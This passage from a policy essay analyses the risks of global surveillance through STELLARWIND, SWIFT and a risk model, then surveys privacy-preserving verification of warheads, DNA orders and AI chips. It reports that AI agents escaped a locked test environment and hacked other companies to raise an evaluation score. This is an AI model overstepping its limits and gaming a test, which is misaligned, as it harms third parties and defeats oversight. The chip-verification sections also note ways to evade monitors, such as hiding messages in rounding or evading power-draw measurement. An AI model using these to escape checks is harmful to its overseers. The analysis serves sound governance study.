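A faction can capture the operator without changing the wording of its mandate. It might win an election, stage a coup or spend years placing its members in the inspectorate. If captured control then became permanent, for instance because AI systems had replaced the staff who might refuse orders, the faction would need to succeed only once. With a 1 per cent chance of capture each year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The real rate would vary, because factions have more reason to capture a more powerful system, but an old institution may also have independent-minded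 staff who are hard to replace.

Bostrom suggests that a government could develop the means for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance but at first use them far less than it could. He quotes a warning about such "turnkey" systems that Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, gave in 2013. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the police could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove, and they would be "too potent a tool of control" if they ever came into the hands of people who used them against the public through "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own secret judgement. Panic and misguided confidence don't require a bad ruler. A decent government that had just lost a city might well panic, and it would only have to change a law to use the cameras without warrants.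 Bostrom accepts that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way.

Unauthorized people can also gain control of a monitoring system. The forum critic points out that if surveillance closed off every other way of causing mass harm, the people who wanted to cause it would apply for jobs in the surveillance administration. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated dormant software for lawful wiretaps in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Future intruders may include AI agents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

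Finally, a surveillance system that works perfectly at home can still do harm abroad. In note 55 of his paper, Bostrom says that it might inspire other governments to build their own without the same democratic safeguards. (He also warns there that someone may subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out, and that bugs or institutional flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation.) Cameras and software are much easier to export than independent courts. A democracy that paid to make wearable tags cheap and reliable would lower their price for everyone. This may have only a modest effect on large authoritarian states, which have plenty of reasons to develop surveillance themselves, but it would probably matter more for poorer dictatorships that now lack the money or the engineers.

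### American telephone records

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to begin a programme called STELLARWIND. Under the programme, the NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Farrell and Newman (2019) recount in *Weaponized Interdependence* that the programme caused consternation inside the administration and that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel eventually found it illegal. In March 2004, the acting attorney general refused to approve parts of it.

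The collection of telephone records continued under a new legal basis. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted that practically all call records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The stated purpose was still counter-terrorism, but the court's reading of "relevant" covered nearly everyone with a telephone.

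The court did limit how analysts could use the records. They could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and could then follow its contacts up to three steps out. If each number had been in touch with 75 others, a single search could still reach about 420,000 numbers (75³). The NSA also broke this rule. In January 2009, the government told the court that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the standard. The judge, Reggie Walton, concluded that the NSA had violated the privacy rules so often that they had never worked effectively, and for several months he required the court's approval for each search.

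Ordinary courts could do little while the programme was secret. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had monitored them. In June, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records. The leak gave Verizon's customers the evidence they needed to sue. Two federal judges disagreed that December on whether the programme was legal. On 7 May 2015, an appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection.

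Section 215 was also about to expire, so Congress had to vote. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June 2015, left the records with the telephone companies and required a court order tied to specific search terms to obtain them. Bulk collection ended that November. The NSA stopped using the narrower replacement in 2019, after technical problems led it to collect records it had no right to. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

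This surveillance shrank again after 14 years. Government lawyers and the secret court restrained parts of it, but bulk collection ended only after a leak, a public lawsuit and an expiry date that forced legislators to act. The programme had also achieved little, which made it far easier to end than one that had visibly saved a city. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The board also saw no evidence of bad faith, and nobody has shown that the White House used the records against political opponents.

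Farrell and Newman note that the reforms after Snowden partly limited the US government's access to American citizens' data. Foreigners got mainly a presidential directive meant to reassure allies that the United States would not use their citizens' information in unduly invasive ways. A German whose messages passed through an American exchange could not put pressure on Congress as Americans could, and most people under a global monitor run by one country would be in the same position.

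### SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, transmits payment instructions between banks. European and American banks created it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and nearly all of the banks depended on it as a central hub.

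Farrell and Newman use SWIFT to explain how states gain power from hubs that nobody designed for that purpose. A state with authority over a hub can read the information passing through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*. It can also cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. (Their chokepoint is a service that everybody uses, whereas the choke points discussed earlier are scarce things that a dangerous activity needs.) The state needs physical or legal control over the hub and domestic institutions that are able and permitted to use it.

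In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, and kept refusing for most of the decade. It compared itself to a telephone operator and said that investigators should go to the banks. After 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel SWIFT with subpoenas, which were hard to resist because SWIFT had a mirror data centre in Virginia that contained its records. SWIFT supplied data to the Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, and the arrangement stayed secret until *The New York Times* revealed it in June 2006.

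Europe also had power over SWIFT, which led to some limits. SWIFT reorganized its storage so that messages within Europe no longer went to Virginia. In February 2010, the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement on American access by 378 votes to 196. The United States sent top officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, to defend the programme. A revised agreement took effect that August. It restricted searches to terrorism, limited the storage of unused data to five years, and required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request.

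That last safeguard was weaker than it looked. In 2011, Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that Europol had approved every written request, even though the requests were too vague to check properly. Europol also received leads from the programme, so it had little reason to refuse. This fits Farrell and Newman's judgement that the dominant coalition in European politics quietly accepted the surveillance as long as the Americans shared the results.

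SWIFT then became a means of punishment. In January 2012, an American campaign group accused it of helping Iran pay for nuclear weapons. On 2 February, a Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT. In March, the EU banned SWIFT from serving the targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, including the central bank. Lazaro Campos, a former SWIFT chief executive, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Iran made reconnection one of its main demands in the nuclear talks, and most of its banks returned in 2016 after the agreement took effect.

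Farrell and Newman think neither the EU nor the United States could easily have acted alone in 2012. The EU would probably not have moved without American pressure, and the United States might have struggled against united European opposition because SWIFT was mainly in Europe. But when President Trump left the Iran agreement in 2018, the EU objected, and SWIFT still removed important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions. SWIFT said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. In 2019, European governments set up an alternative payment channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

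In 20 years, SWIFT went from refusing to help investigators to cutting off a country's banks. Each step had a serious purpose, and many democratic politicians supported it. The official uses were still limited, because the 2010 agreement covered only terrorism and its financing, and excluding banks required a public decision about sanctions. Those limits existed because SWIFT had to satisfy two strong jurisdictions, and they weakened when one of them was willing to threaten SWIFT.

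In the period Farrell and Newman studied, the United States relied heavily on American technology companies to gather information but seldom used them to cut opponents off. It had few legal tools to order such cutoffs, and it believed that an open internet served its interests. In 2009, a US official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown so that Iranian protesters could keep using the service. The request was controversial, and no administration publicly repeated it. A global monitor with police powers would not have these legal limits, because its founders would have given it the authority to exclude and punish from the start.

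### When the assumptions fail

The forum critic first assumed that good people run the surveillance, that it is extremely effective and covers the whole world, and that citizens have agreed to it democratically. Even in this best case, the critic expected people to think less freely and disliked relying so heavily on one defence. The critic then dropped the assumptions one at a time.

If bad people run the system, the result may be lasting tyranny. If it is not very effective, it misses some attackers, harms many innocent people, and may persuade everyone else to stop preparing for disasters. One reader doubted that people would stop preparing, since those who wear seat belts don't seem to drive more recklessly. The critic replied that new policies take time, money and political energy, and that politicians are less likely to spend these on vaccines or air filters if they think surveillance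 has dealt with the danger. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming careless. The same reader suggested that a poor system might still deter attackers who believed it worked. It might for a while, but as the critic answered, a few would try anyway and discover that nobody caught them.

The critic also doubted that citizens would agree to global surveillance, since each person would certainly lose some privacy in exchange for protection against a catastrophe that might not come in their lifetime. Without consent, people have less reason to cooperate, and those in charge can use the system against democracy. This reasoning about consent seems right today, but it would stop being true after a few cities were destroyed, when Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme measures. However, people would then be consenting in panic, which was one of Sanchez's fears.

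Attackers could move to a country without surveillance, or trigger a catastrophe from there. Surveilling countries could warn the others about suspects, but the critic thought this would help only a little and called non-global surveillance ineffective. On the earlier figure of 8,000 would-be attackers, a system that covered 90 per cent of humanity would leave about 800 unwatched even if none moved. Such a system would be hopeless against a pathogen, though it might help somewhat against weapons that destroy one city at a time.

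Assessing the four assumptions separately misses how they interact. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. They are probably not independent, and some conflict. The quickest way to make the system global may be for a powerful state to impose it, but that would sacrifice democratic consent. Excluding dictatorships would keep the system from people likely to abuse it, but would leave a large part of the world unmonitored.

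### Waiting for the danger to appear

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific black ball to come into view before building a system like the Panopticon, because it would take many years to build and make reliable, and longer still to win political support. The warning might be much shorter. A laboratory could publish an ordinary paper one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anybody might use the result for mass murder. In an unfavourable case, governments would have hours or days to respond.

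International cooperation could take even longer. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up institutions, and a country that has agreed may change its mind while others are still deciding. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew they could destroy each other, and Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over US$10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He admits that governments did solve the problem of ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. He adds that stabilizing measures might even be needed before everyone could see the danger, for instance if officials could not explain it without telling people how to build the weapon.

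Some surveillance can be set up much faster than Bostrom estimates. The two American cases, STELLARWIND and the SWIFT programme, began within weeks of 11 September because private companies had already collected the data. Bostrom's estimate applies better to new sensors, trained officers and response units. Where companies already hold detailed records, a government loses less by waiting, but its citizens already live with part of a turnkey system.

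He claims that an early project could make totalitarianism less likely, because a careful, well-intentioned project started in a calm period might forestall a more dangerous one started in a crisis. The history of the telephone records programme gives this some support. The original programme, which began in panic, was secret, rested on doubtful legal reasoning and took 14 years to end, whereas Congress wrote its replacement in public and required a court order for specific search terms.

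The claim depends on whether the safeguards would survive the crisis. If a frightened government could not remove them quickly, the careful project would replace the reckless one. Otherwise, the careful project would have given that government a finished system, and years of good behaviour would have made the public less suspicious. Nobody has tested this on the scale Bostrom has in mind. Legal rules alone seem too weak, since both the Patriot Act and the secret court's ruling stretched older rules after an attack that killed about 3,000 people, far fewer than a black ball would.

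### Early verification tools for AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies made a similar argument about their own industry in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had escaped. The signatories feared that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

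Verification matters because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Each would need evidence that its rivals had slowed down too, and the means of providing it hardly exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, collected several signatories' reasons for starting early. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for verifiable international coordination, though he acknowledged that we might never need it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought it prudent to build trust and infrastructure now because an internationally coordinated slowdown might become urgent at short notice. Thezvi wrote that without this groundwork, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do it "via much worse mechanisms". Bostrom makes a similar point about projects begun in a crisis.

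IFP, a think tank in Washington, answered the letter with 23 recommendations. It said that careful preparation was needed to prevent a haphazard response, and cited a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of the crude measures that frightened politicians might choose. It wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would test verification hardware and coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommended that American officials use their AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Its criteria for early action include avoiding a regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused".

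These proposals are much less dangerous than a Panopticon kept in reserve. A prototype in one data centre can't be used to watch people's homes, and AI chips are a choke point in the earlier sense. Methods that reveal less also take time to develop, and a government in a hurry would probably choose whichever method collected the most information. IFP's recommendation that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing unilaterally needs more care than the others. Such monitoring doesn't need the monitored state's consent and could start sooner, but one government would own it, and no treaty would limit what that government looked for.

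Some critics think this kind of monitoring would achieve too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose response thezvi reproduced, thought the letter understated the danger, and he doubted that human security measures would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, tools that only add oversight would bring the risks of monitoring without much protection. The tools would have to be good enough to support a halt. Others, thezvi notes, object to any groundwork for cooperation as "international tyranny". That objection is too broad, since it applies equally to a test of chip-monitoring hardware and a world police force, but the SWIFT case shows that it is reasonable to ask what later governments might do with the tools.

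### Comparing two risks

The choice involves two risks that move in opposite directions. Let d₀ be the probability that civilization suffers devastation if nobody builds the system, and d₁ the probability if somebody does. Let l₀ and l₁ be the corresponding probabilities of lock-in under a bad regime. If D is the loss from devastation and L the loss from lock-in, building is worthwhile only if

(d₀ − d₁) × D > (l₁ − l₀) × L.

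The left side is the expected loss that the system prevents, and the right side is the expected loss that it adds. (The money it costs and the everyday loss of privacy would count against building as well.)

Suppose the system would reduce the risk of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent but raise the risk of lock-in from 3 to 8 per cent. Building it is then worthwhile only if lock-in is less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation (8D > 5L, where D and L are the harms from devastation and lock-in). These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see which assumptions change the conclusion.

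| Case | Risk of devastation | Risk of lock-in | Building pays only if L/D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as planned | 10% → 2% | 3% → 8% | 1.6 |
| Half as effective | 10% → 6% | 3% → 8% | 0.8 |
| Narrow choke-point system | 10% → 7% | 3% → 4% | 3 |
| A crash project would otherwise be likely | 10% → 2% | 8% → 8% | No limit |

If the two losses are equal, the system is worth building if it works as planned. If it is only half as effective, it is not worth building, because it lowers the risk it was meant to reduce by four percentage points and raises the lock-in risk by five. The lock-in risk stays the same in this example because even a weak system can break up an opposition movement, as in the engineer's country. At equal losses, this system must deliver more than 62.5 per cent (5/8) of its planned protection to be worth building. Its builders would have to predict whether it will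 do so before it has faced the kind of attack it is meant for.

The narrow system prevents less devastation but passes more easily, since it adds little to the risk of lock-in. The last row represents Bostrom's argument about timing. Suppose that without an early project there is a 20 per cent chance of a panic that leads to a crash project. If 15 per cent of crash projects end in lock-in, the risk of lock-in without an early project is 3 per cent, as in the first row. If 40 per cent do, the risk is 8 per cent, and the early project does not increase it. For AI, the risk of lock-in without monitoring may also be higher than it first appears. IFP warns that automated research could concentrate a great deal of power within a leading company, because its internal models might be far more capable than those available to the public.

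L/D is probably the least certain number, and there is little reason to set it at 1. Devastation in Bostrom's sense falls short of extinction, so the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could choose new institutions, which would be impossible under a permanent lock-in. If recovery took a century, a lock-in lasted 10,000 years, and each year of either were equally bad, L/D would be 100, far above every finite limit in the table.

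Some bad regimes that look permanent would eventually fall. If recoverable devastation has a loss of 1, a tyranny that falls within a few decades a loss of 0.5, and a permanent tyranny a loss of 20, then L is 20p + 0.5(1 − p), where p is the share of apparent lock-ins that are truly permanent. In the first row, building is then worthwhile only if p is below about 6 per cent. A devastated civilization might also never recover. If one devastation in ten were as bad as a permanent tyranny, D would rise to 2.9, and building would be worthwhile as long as p stayed below about 21 per cent.

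People who discount the distant future would give L a smaller value, and people who care most about the billions alive today might treat even a small chance of those people dying as decisive. Someone who thinks future generations matter as much as the present one will usually need very strong evidence that a monitoring system can be undone before agreeing to build it. A government could repeat this calculation before each step, from funding research to building a prototype, installing equipment and switching it on. The telephone programme came up for a vote in 2015 because Congress had given Section 215 an expiry date, and the expiry date worked only because voters could still replace the people who ran the programme.

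## Limiting what the monitor can learn

An expiry date limits how long a monitor can operate, but not what it learns in the meantime. The NSA held telephone records in bulk, and its analysts broke a court's rule about which ones they could search. A safer design would keep the records outside the agency and give it only the answers to approved questions, so its analysts couldn't run unapproved searches.

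*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. It gives the example of an explosives-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag is safe and almost nothing else about what is in it.

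### Five components

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. The examples here apply them to an agreement on nuclear warheads.

| Component | What it provides | Example from arms monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | A sealed instrument measures a warhead, and nobody sees the raw readings |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result can't work back to the hidden information | The instrument shows only a green or a red light |
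| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | A tamper-evident tag shows that the warhead came off a particular missile |
| Output verification | The recipient can check the processing | Both sides try the instrument on objects they already know |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the agreed use will not change | Neither side can open or reprogram the instrument without the other |

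Input privacy doesn't guarantee output privacy. Suppose a computer adds up encrypted reports from ten missile bases and publishes only the total. Nobody sees an individual report. But if one base closes for repairs and the total falls from 84 to 76, everyone learns that the base had eight missiles.

Privacy also conflicts with verification, since a state that hides everything about an object gives inspectors no reason to believe that the object is a warhead. Trask and colleagues trace the conflict to three problems. Once people have a copy of information, nothing technical stops them from using it for another purpose (the *copy problem*). It is often hard to prove one fact without revealing others, as when someone proves her age with a driving licence that also shows her address (the *bundling problem*). If a trusted third party such as UNSCOM looks at everything so that nobody else has to,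 it becomes another well-informed party that might abuse what it knows (the *recursive oversight problem*).

They think digital tools can often solve the bundling and oversight problems, but that nobody will ever fully solve the copy problem. It is therefore important to decide what leaves the system.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 500 warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that the objects are real warheads, but detailed measurements would reveal how the state designs its weapons. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

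The method compares each object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. The pattern of counts would reveal the design as an X-ray picture would, so the host state hides it.

1. The two sides agree on a total for every detector, say 5,000 counts.
2. In private, the host preloads each detector with 5,000 minus the count that the template should produce there. Where the template lets 1,200 neutrons through, the host preloads 3,800.
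3. The inspector chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. After the exposure, both sides read the detectors. If the object matches the template, every detector shows about 5,000 and the picture is flat.

Random variation would move a reading of 5,000 up or down by about 71 (the square root of 5,000). If the host had removed some metal and 1,500 neutrons got through instead of 1,200, the detector would show 5,300, an increase of more than four times the usual variation. The preloaded counts also vary randomly, so the final readings scatter by the same amount everywhere and the scatter reveals nothing.

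A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To guard against this, the host brings two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which goes behind the template and which behind the new object. A set prepared for one object produces an uneven picture behind the other. The host's best strategy is to prepare one set for each object, which has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. After ten rounds with freshly prepared detectors, the chance of escaping detection every time is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

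Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations of an unclassified object. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a version and used it to determine whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched without revealing either one. These results show that the physics works, but metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and nobody was trying to protect a real secret or cheat on a treaty.

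The method also needs a genuine template. If the template is fake, 500 fakes that match it will pass inspection. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the template at random from missiles on alert, because a state that relies on those missiles is unlikely to have armed them with dummies. An honest host might also expose part of a warhead's design by positioning it badly. A flat picture reveals nothing, but an uneven one shows where the object and the template differ.

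Later designs try to give the inspector even less information. Many techniques measure a spectrum, which is how the count varies with the energy of the radiation. A spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) therefore proposes an instrument that never records one. The inspector gets only two kinds of counts, one at energies where the material strongly absorbs neutrons and one at energies where it doesn't. The design also avoids the usual digital equipment, so neither side has to search a computer for hidden functions, which is a considerable advantage given the claims about antennas inside UNSCOM's relay stations.

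Inspectors must also keep track of warheads between visits. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that each state publish cryptographic *commitments* to its warhead records. Nobody can read a record from its commitment, but the state can't alter the record after publishing the commitment. When inspectors ask, the state can reveal selected records. So far this system exists as a software prototype and a simulation.

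### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but the orders may contain their customers' trade secrets. The list of hazards is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it to learn what to look for. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a non-profit foundation, is meant to keep both the orders and the list secret.

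The company's software cuts each order into overlapping 30-letter fragments, so an order 3,000 letters long yields 2,971 of them. It then computes a fingerprint H(x) for each fragment x. Fingerprints alone would protect the order poorly, because scientists have published the genomes of many organisms. A screener could compute the fingerprint of every known fragment and compare them with those in the order.

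The software therefore scrambles each fingerprint with a secret random number r and sends H(x)ʳ to several key servers. Each server applies its own share of a secret key k. The software combines their replies and removes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ, the fingerprint scrambled with the whole key. Neither the DNA company nor any single server has that key. The software sends H(x)ᵏ to a database that stores hazards in the same form. If H(x)ᵏ equals an entry in the database, the fragment matches a hazard and the company can stop the order. The database's operator can't read the fragments that don't match.

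*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Carsten Baum, Jens Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 67 million base pairs of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. The results are good evidence that the system can handle ordinary commercial orders, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would look for a company that doesn't screen or try a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Someone able to submit unlimited fragments might also discover much of the list by trial and error, so the key servers have to limit how many requests each user can make.

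### Claims about AI chips

A similar design could help with an AI agreement, because a laboratory's models, code and data are among its most valuable secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A monitor of such activities would need to know four things:

- whether the declared models and outputs came from the computation that their owner describes
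- whether they have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test
- whether known data centres are doing anything undeclared
- whether anyone has a hidden data centre

**Declared work.** A laboratory could publish commitments to copies of its model at regular points during training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a commitment is a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. The laboratory can later reveal chosen parts of the data and show that they match the fingerprint. The monitor would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training run on a computing cluster that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the stretches were false, repeating 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

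This works only if repeating an honest computation gives the same result. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small changes in how they do them can alter the rounding. A cheat could blame a mismatch on these rounding differences, or even hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software for running trained models gives exactly repeatable results, provided the monitor knows the settings that affect the arithmetic. That removes one excuse for a mismatch, but the finding doesn't cover training.

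A zero-knowledge proof could replace the repetition. The laboratory would write its computation as a long list of equations and prove that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without disclosing the numbers. Mathematical shortcuts make such proofs less laborious. One reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, so a billion terms need only about 30 rounds. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. That system still relies on repeated computation and physical monitoring, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable".

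**Safety tests.** A company may not want to hand over its model, and a tester may not want to hand over the questions, because the company could train its model to answer them. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it is running. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). After both sides approved the code, the encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into an enclave at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

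This was a live test of a commercial model, which puts it well ahead of most of the other proposals. But Google was a willing partner. A government that suspected its rival of tampering with the hardware would need much more assurance before it trusted an enclave in the rival's building.

**Chip-hours.** The owner of a known data centre could show that it did nothing undeclared by accounting for the time of every chip. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations per run. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The owner would therefore have to account for almost 97 per cent of the total to rule out one such run.

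Electricity meters could help, but a cheat could still hide a lot of computation from them. As *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains, a monitor can repeat the declared work and measure how much energy it needs. The monitor can't measure secret work this way, because the cheat chooses the number format and the data, which both affect how much energy a calculation takes. The energy per operation also depends on the chip, its software and its cooling, so measurements from the monitor's own cluster won't match exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes taking fingerprints of all the data that enter and leave a cluster. The fingerprints provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, but someone still has to check it.

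A chip could show roughly where it is, without inspectors entering the building, by replying to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

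Another proposed method restricts chips instead of observing them. Inspectors could put a fast network inside a group of, for example, 128 chips, but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, whereas the answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes of text. The slow connection would therefore let the group serve users but make it nearly useless in a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not the code. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this restriction.

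### What is not ready

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around both features built into chips and devices attached to them. Rival states cannot yet be sure that a chip contains no backdoor, and they have no computing cluster that both trust with their secrets. Whichever country designs and makes the chips starts with an advantage.

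The methods available soonest depend on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, and Baker and colleagues say states could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation. These methods give much less control over what else the monitor learns. An engineer who answers questions about an illegal training run may also reveal how the legal ones work.

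More access can often replace missing technology, which makes Scher and Thiergart hopeful about an early agreement. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, that access is what makes states refuse inspection. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that don't trust the monitoring of chips might have to let each other see everything the chips do, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off protects secrets very well but ends everything useful the chips were doing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. AVERI's test gives this view some support for cases where both sides want the check to succeed.

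Commitments and enclaves don't help with hidden data centres, because they provide no information about a building that the monitor doesn't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 top-end chips (measured in Nvidia H100s) if nobody tries to conceal them. If someone does, it can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An agreement that relied on commitments and enclaves would cover only the computing power that its members chose to show. Preloaded detectors likewise can't find a warhead that the host has hidden in a cave.

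Private methods therefore work best on things somebody has already declared. To find undeclared ones, a monitor has to search places where most of what it sees has nothing to do with the agreement. It can limit that search by tracking a scarce item from the factory onwards, which is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings.

### Filterability and repeated questions

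Daley wants any system for monitoring AI chips to meet a standard he calls *filterability*. The system should make it possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors often promise to ignore whatever they don't need, but he thinks such promises aren't enough.

Daley would have a technical body state in advance what each method reveals beyond the verdict. The body would also test how much more leaks when someone repeats the questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but he says it doesn't establish that a whole agreement could be filterable against a hostile state. For large computing clusters, he calls this "conjecture".

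Repetition is a problem because even a perfect yes-or-no answer reveals some information. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a paper on proving that a person wrote a text, calculates a minimum for how much. If true and false claims are equally likely beforehand, a test that accepts every true claim and 5.8 per cent of false ones must reveal at least 0.81 bits each time, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Encryption cannot avoid this, because a verdict that carried no information would be useless to the inspector.

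A few one-bit answers may together reveal sensitive information if the questions are well chosen. Suppose a mobile missile launcher is hidden in a country of a million square kilometres. If an inspector could ask whether it was in the northern half, then whether it was in the eastern half of that, and keep halving the area, 20 answers would locate it to within a square kilometre. The questions in a real agreement would be less convenient for an attacker, but a weekly statement about whether a large training run was under way would still give a rival the dates of every such run over a year.

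The obvious way to restrict what a monitor learns is to limit how many questions it can ask. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside a secure enclave examines confidential files and answers only true or false. A fixed limit on questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, even if the questioner is malicious. That protects a large collection of files well, but not a short and valuable secret. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in four sessions, so the limit has to cover all sessions and everyone who might share the answers.

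Data from outside the monitoring system are harder to control, because a limit on questions doesn't apply to satellites, intercepted messages or spies. In the earlier example of the ten missile bases, the change in the total revealed the size of one base only because someone knew which base had closed. Daley accepts that some leakage is inevitable and that safeguards within an agreement can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing inferences from other sources.

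Daley suggests that states begin testing these systems together before they negotiate. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later used its ideas in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The experts needed two decades, and Daley doubts that states will have nearly that long with AI.

### When a check needs someone's judgement

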